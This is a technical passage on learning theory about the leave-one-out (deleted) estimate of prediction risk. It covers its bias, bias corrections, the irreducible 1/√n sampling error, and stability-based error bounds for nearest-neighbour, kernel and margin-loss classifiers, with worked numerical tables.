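For a k-nearest-neighbour rule, removing an example can change the prediction at a fresh x only if the example was among the k nearest to x. This has probability k/n, so with the 0-1 loss the bias is at most k/n. The bound is loose for the distribution in the earlier five-point example, where the nearest-neighbour rule has Rₙ = 1/(2(n + 1)) + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. At n = 5 the bias is 0.032, as found earlier, and the bound is 0.2. At n = 100 the bias is 0.00005 and the bound is 0.01.

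The next table compares ordinary least squares, ridge regression and an interpolating rule, which fits its sample exactly. All rows have n = 50 and independent standard Gaussian inputs. In the last two rows, the squared length of the true coefficient vector is σ². When d exceeds n, many linear rules fit the sample exactly, and the algorithm chooses the one with the smallest coefficients. The ridge figures come from a large-sample approximation to the eigenvalues of XᵀX.

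| Rule | d | R₅₀/σ² | R₄₉/σ² | Bias/σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 10 | 1.256 | 1.263 | 0.007 |
| Least squares | 45 | 12.25 | 16 | 3.75 |
| Ridge, λ = 45 | 45 | 1.588 | 1.594 | 0.006 |
| Smallest exact fit | 55 | 13.59 | 10.91 | −2.68 |

The penalty lowers the risk at d = 45 and nearly eliminates the bias, because no single example can then move the coefficients far.

In the last row the bias is negative, so the deleted estimate is optimistic. The rule trained on 49 examples is better than the rule trained on 50 because the exact fit gets worse as n approaches d from below, since it has to bend further to pass through each additional noisy label. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) examines kernel regression as its penalty goes to zero, at the point where the kernel matrix has rank n − 1. There the deleted estimate grows at least in proportion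 to n, multiplied by a random factor. Much of such a peak can be real, since the true risk also peaks near that point, but the risks at n − 1 and n can differ greatly there.

### Correcting the bias

If the linear model is correct, the inputs are Gaussian and σ² is known, least squares needs no deletions at all. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, add to the training error a term that makes it exactly unbiased for Rₙ:

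σ²(d/n)(2 + (d + 1)/(n − d − 1))

For n = 50 and d = 45, the training error averages 0.1σ² and the added term is 12.15σ², for a total of 12.25σ². For cases where the linear model is wrong, Rosset and Tibshirani developed a version that also uses the shortcut for deleted residuals. In their simulations it was typically slightly better than the deleted estimate.

Burman's correction works with any algorithm. For each of the n deleted rules, it computes how much worse that rule does on the whole sample than the full rule, then subtracts the average of these differences from D(S). In the Gaussian least-squares setting, it subtracts σ²d/(n(n − d − 2)) on average, which is a fraction (n − d − 1)/n of the bias. The correction therefore removes 78% of the bias when d = 10, where the bias hardly matters, but only 8% when d = 45, where it does matter.

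*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* proposes a correction that needs only one training run. It starts from the training error and adds, for each example, the first-order effect on that example's loss of reducing its weight in training. The paper states that this one term "debiases the entire family" of cross-validation estimates, because it is the same however many examples one leaves out. But that is also its weakness. Leaving out one example and leaving out half the sample have different expectations, Rₙ₋₁ and the average risk at n/2, so a term common to both cannot capture the difference, which sits entirely in the second-order remainder. For least squares, the corrected training error is

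(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ² + (2/(n − 1)) Σᵢ hᵢeᵢ²

where eᵢ is the ordinary residual. At n = 50 it averages 1.11σ² for d = 10 and 0.28σ² for d = 45, against true averages of 1.26σ² and 12.25σ². Even in the easy case its bias is about 20 times that of the deleted estimate.

Another approach is to estimate part of the learning curve. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) fits a power law to the cross-validation loss as a function of the number of held-out points, which requires at least three rounds of cross-validation. One could extrapolate such a curve to the full sample size, but for leave-one-out the change in risk from n − 1 to n examples is usually small compared with the noise in the fitted points.

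In most problems the correction isn't worth the effort. At n = 50 and d = 10, the squared bias is less than a thousandth of the squared sampling error. A large bias, as at d = 45, is a sign that the algorithm is close to breaking down, and adding a penalty or dropping features then improves both the rule and the estimate.

### Why a small bias says little about one sample

The identity concerns the average over all samples, but an analyst has only one. For some algorithms, D(S) typically falls within order 1/√n of R(S), but for others it does not. Kearns and Ron describe the intuition behind this rate, which is that it would hold if the n deleted tests were independent trials of the true error. The tests are not independent.

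Unbiasedness alone guarantees very little. Since losses are not negative, Markov's inequality implies that D(S) is at least four times Rₙ₋₁ on at most a quarter of samples. There is no similar guarantee against low values, since an estimate that is 0 on half of all samples and 2Rₙ₋₁ on the other half is also unbiased for Rₙ₋₁. The identity also does not connect D(S) to the R(S) of the same sample. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and the majority rule ignores the inputs and predicts the more common label. Its true risk is 0.5 on every sample, and the bias of D(S) is zero at every n. Yet when the labels split evenly, removing any example puts its label in the minority, so the rule mispredicts every removed example and D(S) is 1.

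We cannot observe this kind of error directly from the data we have. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that repeatedly partitioning one data set shows the variation due to the split, but not the variation between data sets. Leave-one-out has only one possible partition, so repeating it with a deterministic algorithm gives the same number every time.

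## The sampling error of order 1/√n that remains under perfect stability

Suppose a hospital predicts survival after an operation with a published rule that it never adjusts to its own patients. This is a constant learning algorithm, because it returns the same rule h for every sample. Removing an example does not change h, so β = 0 under every definition of stability. The deleted estimate has zero bias because Rₙ₋₁ = Rₙ, but it still differs from the true risk on most samples.

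Let p be the probability that h errs on a fresh patient. Every deleted rule is h itself, so nD(S) is simply the number of patients in the sample on whom h errs. This count has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p). The true risk R(S) is p on every sample, and so

MSE = np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, start from this case and note that the formula holds for any number of folds. It holds for the training error too, because all these estimates are the same number when nobody fits the rule to the data. The square root of the MSE gives the size of a typical error:

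| n | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0158 |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |

The variance is of order 1/n, so the typical error is of order 1/√n, and halving that error takes four times as many patients. With p = 0.5, a typical error of 0.01 requires 2,500 patients and one of 0.001 requires 250,000.

Errors of this size are common. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the estimate is off by 0.04 or more on 24% of samples. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, prove a lemma that covers p = 0.5 at every n. If each error counts as +1 and each correct prediction as −1, and T is the total, then D(S) = 1/2 + T/(2n). The mean of T² is n, and the mean of T⁴ is at most 3n². The Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can fall far below its mean, then gives T² > n/4 with probability at least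 (3/4)² × n²/(3n²) = 3/16. By symmetry, T exceeds √n/2 with probability at least 3/32, in which case D(S) is too high by more than 1/(4√n). This bound is loose, since the actual probability at n = 100 is 0.31.

For other losses, the MSE of the constant algorithm is the variance of ℓ(h, z) over fresh examples, divided by n. If the loss lies between 0 and M, this variance is at most R(M − R), where R is the true risk, and therefore at most M²/4. The MSE reaches its maximum of M²/(4n) when the loss equals 0 or M with probability 1/2 each.

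Constant algorithms are also essentially the only perfectly stable ones. If removing z₁ never changes the loss on a fresh example, that loss does not depend on z₁. The same holds for every other example in the sample, so the loss does not depend on the sample at all. The memorising algorithm differs from a constant rule only at the inputs in its sample, so the formula applies with p = 1 and correctly gives an MSE of 0. Perfect error stability is not enough, because the majority rule has it when the labels are fair coin flips, yet its deleted estimate can be far off.

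### The same term in general bounds

Bounds that cover all algorithms also contain this sampling term. Lemma 9 of Bousquet and Elisseeff bounds the MSE of the deleted estimate by M²/2m plus a multiple of the hypothesis stability, where m is the sample size. The corresponding theorem in Lei's review has B²/n plus a stability term. M and B are upper bounds on the loss. For the 0-1 loss at n = 100 and perfect stability, the two results limit the root-mean-square error to 0.071 and 0.1, while its true worst-case value is 0.05.

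In Lei's proof, the term B²/n comes from squaring D(S), which gives a sum of n² products of two losses, divided by n². In n of these products, a loss is multiplied by itself. Each of these n products has a mean of at most B², so together they contribute at most nB²/n² = B²/n.

Lei also breaks the distance from D(S) to R(S) into steps, going from D(S) to the average true risk of the deleted rules, then to Rₙ₋₁, then to Rₙ and finally to R(S). For a constant algorithm, every quantity after D(S) equals p, so the whole error arises in the first step, which Lei attributes to sampling variability in the evaluation.

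As Bousquet and Elisseeff remark, the term M²/2m cannot be avoided even for a very stable algorithm. It is variance, since the bias is 0 when removing an example changes nothing, but they write that it "somehow corresponds to the bias". The wording may reflect a footnote in the same paper, where they loosely describe bias as the best achievable error and variance as the difference between the typical error and the best one. M²/2m would count as bias in that loose sense, because it is the part of the bound that even the most stable algorithm has.

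The constant is also twice the true worst case. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on zᵢ of the rule trained without it, and r for its mean. Because ℓᵢ² is at most Mℓᵢ, the part of the bound that does not involve stability is (1/n) E[ℓᵢ(M − ℓⱼ)], for two different examples i and j. These losses can depend on each other, so Bousquet and Elisseeff separate them with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E[ℓᵢ(M − ℓⱼ)] ≤ √(E ℓᵢ² × E (M − ℓⱼ)²) ≤ M√(r(M − r)) ≤ M²/2

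For a constant algorithm the losses are independent, and the expectation on the left is exactly r(M − r), which is at most M²/4. The factor of 2 arises because the inequality allows for dependence between the losses, which is absent under perfect stability.

Later work has greatly reduced the instability term in such bounds, mainly for the training error, but the sampling term remains. For losses between 0 and 1, Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, bound the mean squared gap by order β² + 1/n, where β is the uniform stability, so 1/n remains when β = 0. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, point out that the corresponding 1/√n cannot be removed in general from high-probability bounds, because it appears even for algorithms that always return the same rule. Nguyen-Cung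 and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors. When β = 0, the worst-case gap is of order M√(log(1/δ)/n), except on a fraction δ of samples. These results also apply to the deleted estimate when β = 0, because it then equals the training error.

Liu and Lu's lower bound shows where the 1/√n term comes from. In their construction, half of all examples have roughly twice the loss of the other half, and a stable algorithm can do little to change this. With probability at least 3/32, a sample contains at least √n/2 more low-loss examples than high-loss ones. This imbalance alone puts the training error below the risk by an amount of order M/√n.

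### Why a better estimator does not help

No other estimator can do much better without knowing the distribution. Suppose two hospitals use the same published rule, which errs on 50% of patients at one and 55% at the other. The errors occur at random, so nothing else in the records distinguishes the hospitals. Someone receives 100 records from one of them and has to estimate the error rate there.

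Any estimate can be turned into a guess about which hospital sent the records, by choosing the 50% hospital if the estimate is below 0.525 and the 55% hospital otherwise. This guess is right whenever the estimate is within 0.025 of the truth. So no estimator can be that accurate at both hospitals more often than the best possible guess is right. The best rule is to choose the 55% hospital when there are 53 or more errors, and it is wrong about 31% of the time at either hospital. Every estimator therefore misses by 0.025 or more on at least about 31% of samples from one or both hospitals.

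The same argument works for larger n if the two rates are 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(2√n). The expected numbers of errors then differ by √n/2, which is also about the standard deviation of each count, so the two distributions overlap just as much at n = 1,000,000 as at n = 100. Every estimator misses by at least 1/(4√n) on about 31% of samples at one of the hospitals.

For a constant rule under the 0-1 loss, the estimator with the smallest possible worst-case error adds √n/2 to the number of errors and √n to the number of tests before dividing. Its typical error is 1/(2(√n + 1)) for every p. At n = 100 this is 0.045, slightly below the deleted estimate's worst case of 0.05, which occurs at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, however, the deleted estimate has a typical error of only 0.030.

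The argument may not apply when something about the distribution is known in advance. In Gaussian least squares with known noise variance σ², one could compute Rₙ from its formula and report it without testing anything. With a fixed number of features, R(S) typically differs from Rₙ by an amount of order 1/n. But the two hospitals would then have known, different noise levels, so no one would need the records to tell them apart.

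### A fresh test set of the same size

If the hospital tested the published rule on n new patients, the number of errors would again be binomial, and the estimated risk would have the same MSE of p(1 − p)/n. Nachum and colleagues use an independent test set of size n as their benchmark for cross-validation, with an MSE of 1/(4n) when the labels are fair coin flips. A perfectly stable algorithm reaches this benchmark without any new data. If the hospital instead held out 20 of its 100 patients and tested the rule only on those, the typical error at p = 0.1 would be 0.067 instead of 0.030.

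A fresh test set of n points estimates the risk R(S) of a trained rule with an MSE of R(S)(1 − R(S))/n, however unstable the algorithm is, because the rule stays fixed during testing. The deleted estimate has no such guarantee. In the earlier five-point example, the trained rule had a true risk of 0.025, but the deleted estimate was 0.4, from two errors in five tests. Five fresh points would produce two or more errors only 0.6% of the time, so sampling error alone is a poor explanation. Most of the error came from testing rules that differed from the trained one.

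### When the loss hardly varies

The sampling term is irreducible only in general. Its size depends on how much the loss varies between examples, and a rule that rarely errs has a loss that hardly varies. For n = 1,000:

| p | Typical error | As a share of p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0158 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0095 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0031 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 100% |

In the last row the typical error is 1/n, far below 1/√n ≈ 0.032. It is also as large as the risk itself, so the estimate shows that the rule is very good but gives little information about whether it errs once in 500 cases or once in 5,000.

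In the recent bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, the sampling term depends on the variance of the trained rule's loss, which is at most R(S)(M − R(S)). If the true risk and the uniform stability are both of order 1/n, the whole bound is of order 1/n at a fixed level of confidence. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy prove a version that uses the training error, which the analyst can observe. For any η > 0, the true risk is at most (1 + η) times the training error, plus terms that involve only the stability and M/n. When the training error is near zero, no term of order 1/√n remains.

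If a constant rule makes no errors on 1,000 examples, its error probability p is very probably small, because a rule with p = 0.003 would make no errors on that many examples only 5% of the time. If the rule were wrong on half of the examples, the uncertainty in p would be several hundredths. For trained rules, reducing the sampling term can conflict with stability, as Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy illustrate with ridge regression. Weakening the penalty reduces the training error but can make the algorithm less stable, so the sampling term may shrink while the stability term grows.

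The loss can be nearly constant without the risk being low. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a rule always forecasts a probability of 0.5, with squared error as the loss. The loss is (0.5 − y)² = 0.25 whether y is 0 or 1, so the deleted estimate equals the true risk, 0.25, at every sample size. Nachum and colleagues accordingly write in their 2025 paper that the variance of the test losses "typically" contributes an irreducible floor of order 1/n.

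### An artificial algorithm with no error at all

The same 2025 paper contains a stranger exception, in which the deleted losses vary a great deal but the MSE is zero. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the label is 1 when x is above 1/2. Let q be the fraction of 1s among the n labels in the sample. The algorithm behaves differently at the two sample sizes that matter:

- From n examples, it returns the rule that predicts 1 between 1/2 − q/2 and 1 − q/2, and 0 elsewhere.
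- From n − 1 examples, it ignores the data and always predicts 0.

In a sample of four points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.8, only the last has label 1, so q = 1/4, and the trained rule predicts 1 between 0.375 and 0.875. It errs between 0.375 and 0.5, where it should predict 0, and between 0.875 and 1, where it should predict 1. Each interval has length 0.125, so R(S) = 0.25. The deleted rules all predict 0 and are wrong only about the point at 0.8, so D(S) is also 0.25.

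The trained rule errs on two stretches, each of length q/2, so R(S) = q. Each deleted rule errs exactly when the removed label is 1, so D(S) = q. The gap between them is therefore zero for every sample, even though removing any example changes the prediction on half of all inputs.

The variance formula for the gap shows how the sampling error disappears. Both D(S) and R(S) equal q, whose variance is 1/(4n), and so does their covariance:

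Var(G) = 1/(4n) + 1/(4n) − 2/(4n) = 0

D(S) is as noisy as it would be for any constant rule that errs half the time, but here the algorithm turns sampling variation into real errors. When the sample happens to contain too many 1s, the trained rule's risk and the deleted estimate rise by exactly the same amount.

The example is consistent with the two-hospital argument, because the algorithm works only for the distribution it was designed for. If the inputs stay uniform but the labels are fair coin flips, every rule has a true risk of 1/2. D(S) is still the fraction of 1s in the sample, so the MSE is again 1/(4n).

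The example matters mainly for theory, because it contradicts a theorem Kearns and Ron published in 1997. The theorem states that the deleted estimate can be accurate only if the algorithm has good error stability. For this algorithm at n = 2, removing a training example changes the true risk by 1/4 on average, yet the estimate is perfect. According to Nachum and colleagues, the proof is wrong because it doesn't account for positive and negative deviations canceling. They say it is unclear in general when such stability is necessary.

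### Faster rates for excess risk

An unavoidable error of order 1/√n is compatible with the many theorems in learning theory that have rates of order 1/n, because those theorems concern the excess risk. The excess risk is R(S) minus the smallest true risk of any rule in the class from which the algorithm chooses. Both terms are true risks, whereas the error of the deleted estimate is the difference between an average over n examples and a true risk.

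A constant algorithm that happens to return the best rule in the class has an excess risk of exactly 0, but its deleted estimate still has an MSE of p(1 − p)/n. A less trivial case is an algorithm that ignores the inputs and predicts the mean label of its sample, ȳ, under squared loss. Let the labels be Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The best constant prediction is μ, with a risk of 1, and the trained rule has a risk of 1 + (ȳ − μ)². The excess risk is therefore (ȳ − μ)², which is 1/n on average. With n = 1,000:

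| Quantity | Typical size |
| --- | --- |
| Excess risk of the trained rule | 0.001 |
| Error of the deleted estimate | 0.045 |

The analyst can be confident that the rule's risk is within a few thousandths of the best possible and still not know that risk to within 0.04.

Excess risk can shrink faster because each rule is compared with the best rule on the same examples, so much of the noise cancels. Comparisons between competing models benefit from the same cancellation. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy rely on the Bernstein condition, which requires, for every rule in the class, that the mean squared difference between its loss and that of a best rule is at most B times its excess risk, where B is a constant unrelated to the B in Lei's bound. If a rule has excess risk e, the sampling error in comparing it with the best rule is of order √(Be/n). The worse rule can have the lower average loss on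 the sample only if e is no larger than about this error, and e ≤ √(Be/n) implies e ≤ B/n. In the Gaussian example, B is about 4 for predictions close to μ, so the argument gives 4/n, while the true average is 1/n.

This sketch ignores the fact that the algorithm chooses its rule from the same data, and stability is used to handle this dependence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan asked in 2009 whether empirical risk minimisers have an excess risk of order 1/n with high probability when the loss is strongly convex and has bounded slope. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved that they do, up to a factor of log n, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor in 2026. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also reach order 1/n² under further conditions on the loss, when the noise in its gradient at the best rule shrinks as n grows. They show by counterexample that this rate cannot hold in general without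 a restriction on the noise.

These rates don't help a hospital estimate how often its rule errs. To turn a bound on the excess risk into an estimate of R(S), the hospital would need the risk of the best rule in the class. That risk is also unknown, and estimating it from n patients reintroduces an error of order 1/√n.

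## Bounding the extra error from instability

When an algorithm responds to its data, the deleted estimate tests n rules that nobody will use, so it can be wrong by more than the sampling error. In 1978, Rogers and Wagner found a bound on the total error that holds for every distribution. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, give it a simple form for the 0-1 loss:

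MSE ≤ 1/n + 6P

Here P is the probability that deleting one training example changes the prediction at a new x. Devroye and Wagner state the inequality for local rules, which use only the k examples closest to x, but it holds for any symmetric algorithm. For a loss between 0 and M, the bound is M²/n + 6Mβ, where β is the hypothesis stability.

### Proof by swapping examples

The following proof is a version of the one in Lei. Let [T | z] be the loss on z of the rule trained on T, and let z and z′ be two fresh examples.

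**Expand the square.** The MSE is E R² − 2 E[RD] + E D². Because the algorithm is symmetric, three averages determine it almost completely:

- a = E [S | z][S | z′], which equals E R²
- b = E [S | z][S∖1 | z₁], which equals E[RD]
- c = E [S∖1 | z₁][S∖2 | z₂], the average product of two different deleted losses

The squares of the n losses in D² add the sampling term, which is at most M²/n, so the MSE is at most M²/n + (a − b) + (c − b).

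All the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging the names of two of them leaves an expectation unchanged. Exchanging z′ and z₁ in a gives a = E [S′ | z][S′ | z₁], where S′ is S with z′ in place of z₁. This has the same test points as b. Exchanging z and z₂ in b gives b = E [S″ | z₂][S″∖1 | z₁], where S″ is S with z in place of z₂. This has the same test points as c.

Turning a into b takes three steps. The training set behind the loss on z changes from S′ to S, which takes one deletion and one addition, and the training set behind the loss on z₁ changes from S′ to S∖1, which takes one deletion. None of these training sets contains the point on which its rule is tested, so each step changes a loss by at most β on average. The other loss in the product is at most M, so a − b is at most 3Mβ. Turning c into b also takes three steps, so c − b is at most 3Mβ. Adding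 these two bounds to the M²/n term gives M²/n + 6Mβ.

Both terms can be halved. After another renaming, the three steps with a plus sign pair with the three with a minus sign. The two steps in each pair share the same change in loss, so together they equal that change times the difference of two losses. That difference is at most M in size, so the six steps contribute at most 3Mβ in total. Treating the n squares more carefully reduces the sampling term to M²/2n. Devroye and Wagner (1979) proved this sharper form as a lemma for the 0-1 loss in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, and Bousquet and Elisseeff later extended it to other bounded losses.

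### Nearest neighbours

For a k-nearest-neighbour rule, P is at most k/n, the chance that the deleted example was among the k closest to x. Even then the deletion usually changes nothing, because one vote rarely decides the outcome. With two classes, Devroye and Wagner show that the vote is close enough with probability at most 4/√(2πk). Multiplying the two probabilities gives

MSE ≤ 1/n + 24√k/(√(2π) n)

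With k = 5 and n = 1,000, the square root of this bound is 0.15. The sampling error alone is at most 0.016.

We can calculate how much of the difference is real in a simple case. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and no two distances are equal. Every rule then has a true risk of 0.5, so the MSE is the variance of D(S). Two deleted losses are correlated only if the two examples are among each other's five nearest neighbours. Their covariance is then a quarter of the probability that the other four votes split evenly for both examples. That probability is at most 3/8. Each example has at most five such partners, so the MSE lies between 0.25/n and 0.72/n, whatever the number of features.

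The next table shows how far the successive bounds are from this value at k = 5 and n = 1,000.

| Bound | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Rogers and Wagner, 1978: (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n² | at most 0.174 |
| With the chance of a close vote | at most 0.150 |
| The same, with both terms halved | at most 0.106 |
| Halved terms and the exact P for coin-flip labels | at most 0.058 |
| Direct calculation for coin-flip labels | 0.016 to 0.027 |

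In the fourth row, P is 5/n times 3/16. A deletion changes the prediction only if the other four votes split evenly and the sixth neighbour, which replaces the deleted one, has a different label.

The bound shows that, for fixed k, the error shrinks like 1/√n for every distribution and every number of features. To compute the bound, an analyst needs to know only n about the data. But 0.15 is a ceiling over all distributions, and it is far too pessimistic as an estimate of the likely error on one data set.

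The bound is also a poor guide to choosing k. It grows with k, although Bousquet and Elisseeff remark that a vote among many neighbours seems more robust to noise. But the growth is partly real, because when k is close to n the rule is almost the majority rule, whose MSE can be of order 1/√n.

For more confidence than the MSE provides, Devroye and Wagner prove that the error exceeds ε with probability at most

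2 exp(−nε²/18) + 6 exp(−nε³/(108k(2 + γ)))

where γ is the largest number of points that can share a nearest neighbour. It is 2 on a line and 6 in the plane. The exponential decay looks much better than anything the MSE gives, but the constants are large. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability for k = 5 in the plane, this bound needs about 21 million examples. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the MSE bound takes about 45,000. The exponential bound needs fewer examples only if the permitted failure probability is below about one in 23,000. Bousquet and Elisseeff write that bounds of this kind do not depend on k, but k does appear in the exponent here.

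### Rules in which every example may vote

Potential function rules let each example vote with a weight that depends on its distance from x. The simplest version gives one vote to every example within a fixed radius. If the radius is large, an example can vote on every prediction rather than only a fraction k/n of them. A deletion changes the prediction whenever the two classes are within about one vote of each other, which happens with probability of order 1/√n for fair-coin labels.

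For two classes, Devroye and Wagner prove that

MSE ≤ 1/(2n) + 24p/√n

where p is the ratio of the largest possible vote to the smallest nonzero one. With equal votes, p = 1. The MSE is now of order 1/√n, so the typical error shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Getting the square root of the bound down to 0.1 takes nearly 6 million examples. For Gaussian weights the ratio is infinite, because a distant example still has a tiny vote, and Devroye and Wagner did not know whether their theorem extends to that case.

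The rate cannot be improved for the simplest version. If the radius exceeds the spread of the data, this version is the majority rule, and with fair-coin labels, an even split makes the deleted estimate wrong by 0.5. At n = 1,000, such a split has probability 0.025 and alone contributes 0.006 to the MSE, about 25 times the largest possible sampling term.

### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

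Bousquet and Elisseeff give two bounds on the true risk that hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Their Theorem 11 applies Chebyshev's inequality to the halved MSE bound, with β the hypothesis stability:

R(S) ≤ D(S) + √((M² + 6Mnβ)/(2nδ))

Theorem 12 requires β to be the uniform stability, which is a much stronger condition, and in return depends on δ only through a logarithm:

R(S) ≤ D(S) + β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

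The proof bounds how much the gap between the true risk and D(S) can change when one training example is replaced. The true risk changes by at most 2β, because a replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, and each changes the risk by at most β. In D(S), the loss on the replaced example can change by up to M, which changes the average by at most M/n, and the other losses change by at most 2β each. The gap changes by at most the sum of these, 4β + M/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of n independent examples is rarely far from its mean if no single example can change it much. Applying this to the gap gives the last term of the bound. The middle term, β, accounts for the bias.

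Strictly, two of the four βs should be the stability at n − 1 examples, which is slightly larger. Bousquet and Elisseeff use the value at n instead, but the difference is negligible when β = 1/n.

Take n = 1,000 and M = 1. The table gives the allowance that each theorem adds to D(S).

| Theorem | β | Allowance at 95% | Allowance at 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 1/n | 0.26 | 1.87 |
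| 12 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 1/n | 0.19 | 0.29 |

An allowance above 1 gives no information, because the loss never exceeds 1. Even in the better case, where the allowance is 0.19, a deleted estimate of 0.10 guarantees only that the true risk is below 0.30. About four fifths of that allowance comes from the term 4nβ, even though deleting one example can change any loss by at most β = 1/n = 0.001.

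### The training error under uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove both theorems for the training error, with nearly the same allowances, a similarity they call "striking". For Theorem 12, the similarity arises because uniform stability covers every test point, including the deleted one. Each deleted loss is therefore within β of the corresponding training loss, so the two averages are within β of each other on every sample. If β = 0.001, someone who has the training error gains almost nothing by computing D(S), and no theorem based on uniform stability alone can show a large advantage for the deleted estimate.

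This closeness has a useful consequence, which is that every later improvement for the training error carries over to the deleted estimate at a cost of β. Theorem 12 is informative only if β is well below 1/√n. At β = 1/√n, its stability term is 4.9 at 95% confidence, however large n is. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen recount how later authors reduced this term. At β = 1/√n, with M and the confidence level fixed, the stability terms have these orders:

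| Work | Order of the stability term |
| --- | --- |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2020 | log n/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | 1/√n |

The last result answers a question that Bousquet and colleagues asked in 2020. Its stability term is of order β log(1/δ), which a matching lower bound shows cannot be improved. But the central inequality has a factor of 15, so the older explicit formula can still give a smaller allowance when n is moderate and β is about 1/n.

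### Which algorithms are uniformly stable

Bousquet and Elisseeff study algorithms that choose a function f to minimise the average loss plus λ‖f‖², where the norm comes from a kernel. To keep the formulas short, suppose that the similarity of any x to itself is at most 1, as it is for a Gaussian kernel. If the loss is convex and its slope in the prediction is at most σ, then

β ≤ σ²/(2λn)

The penalty limits how much deleting one example can change the fitted function. Let Δ be the difference between the function fitted without the example at xᵢ and the one fitted to all n examples. Each function minimises its own criterion, so ‖Δ‖² ≤ σ|Δ(xᵢ)|/(2λn). With this kernel, |Δ(x)| ≤ ‖Δ‖ for every x, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ σ/(2λn). Deleting one example therefore changes any prediction by at most σ/(2λn) and any loss by at most σ²/(2λn).

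For a support vector machine the slope is 1, so deleting an example moves its output by at most 1/(2λn) at any x. For ridge regression with labels between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff give β ≤ 2B²/(λn). Their bound uses a slope of 2B, which is correct only if all the predictions also lie between 0 and B. The penalty alone guarantees only that the predictions are at most B/√λ in size. Using that limit instead multiplies the constant by (1 + 1/√λ)², which is 4 at λ = 1 and about 17 at λ = 0.1.

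The criterion here averages the losses, while the ridge criterion behind the leverage formula sums them, so a ridge penalty of 45 with 50 examples corresponds to λ = 0.9 here. If the ridge penalty stays fixed as n grows, λ shrinks like 1/n and the bound on β does not shrink. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that their results are informative only when λ is much larger than 1/√n, and that no theory guarantees that the λ that suits the data will be that large.

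### Classification and the margin loss

None of this helps directly with the 0-1 loss, for which β is 1 unless the algorithm makes the same predictions whatever the sample. With β = 1, Theorem 12 gives an allowance of more than 150 at n = 1,000.

Bousquet and Elisseeff get around this by using the real-valued output of the classifier, whose sign is the prediction. With labels −1 and 1, the product y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. For a chosen width γ > 0, the margin loss is

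- 1 if y f(x) ≤ 0
- 1 − y f(x)/γ if y f(x) is between 0 and γ
- 0 if y f(x) ≥ γ

A small change in the output can now cause only a small change in the loss. If deleting an example moves the output by at most β, the margin loss moves by at most β/γ. The margin loss is also never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on its risk is an upper bound on the error probability. Theorem 12 then gives

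R(S) ≤ D_γ(S) + β/γ + (4nβ/γ + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where R(S) is the probability of error and D_γ(S) is the deleted estimate computed with the margin loss. The result limits the risk from above, but it does not show that the ordinary deleted estimate, which counts errors, is close to R(S).

A larger γ makes the loss more stable but gives more correct predictions a positive loss. The support vector machine's output never exceeds 1/(2λ) in absolute value, so any γ above that value gives every prediction a positive loss. At γ = 1/(2λ), the bound on β/γ is exactly 1/n. At n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, 0.19 is therefore the smallest allowance this argument can give without assigning a positive loss to every prediction.

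The theorem also requires the analyst to fix γ before seeing the data. Another version allows any γ up to a fixed limit, but it multiplies β by e ≈ 2.7 and adds a slowly growing term. Together, these changes raise an allowance of 0.19 to nearly 0.9 when γ is a tenth of the limit.

### Sanity checks for empirical risk minimisers

An algorithm that minimises only the training error has no penalty to stabilise it. Suppose a class contains two rules with nearly the same true risk that disagree on many inputs. One more example can make the algorithm switch from one to the other, which changes many predictions but hardly changes the risk. Kearns and Ron could not rule out such switches, so they based their bounds on error stability, which requires only that the risk change little.

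Their bounds involve the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line classifiers in the plane, d = 3. For an algorithm that minimises the training error exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|D(S) − R(S)| ≤ (8/δ)√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)

The proof starts from the fact that D(S) is never below the training error. Suppose the trained rule makes e errors on the sample, one of them on zᵢ. It makes e − 1 errors on the other examples, so the rule trained without zᵢ makes at most e − 1 errors on them. If that rule got zᵢ right, it would make at most e − 1 errors on the whole sample, and the trained rule would not minimise the training error. So every training error is also a deleted error.

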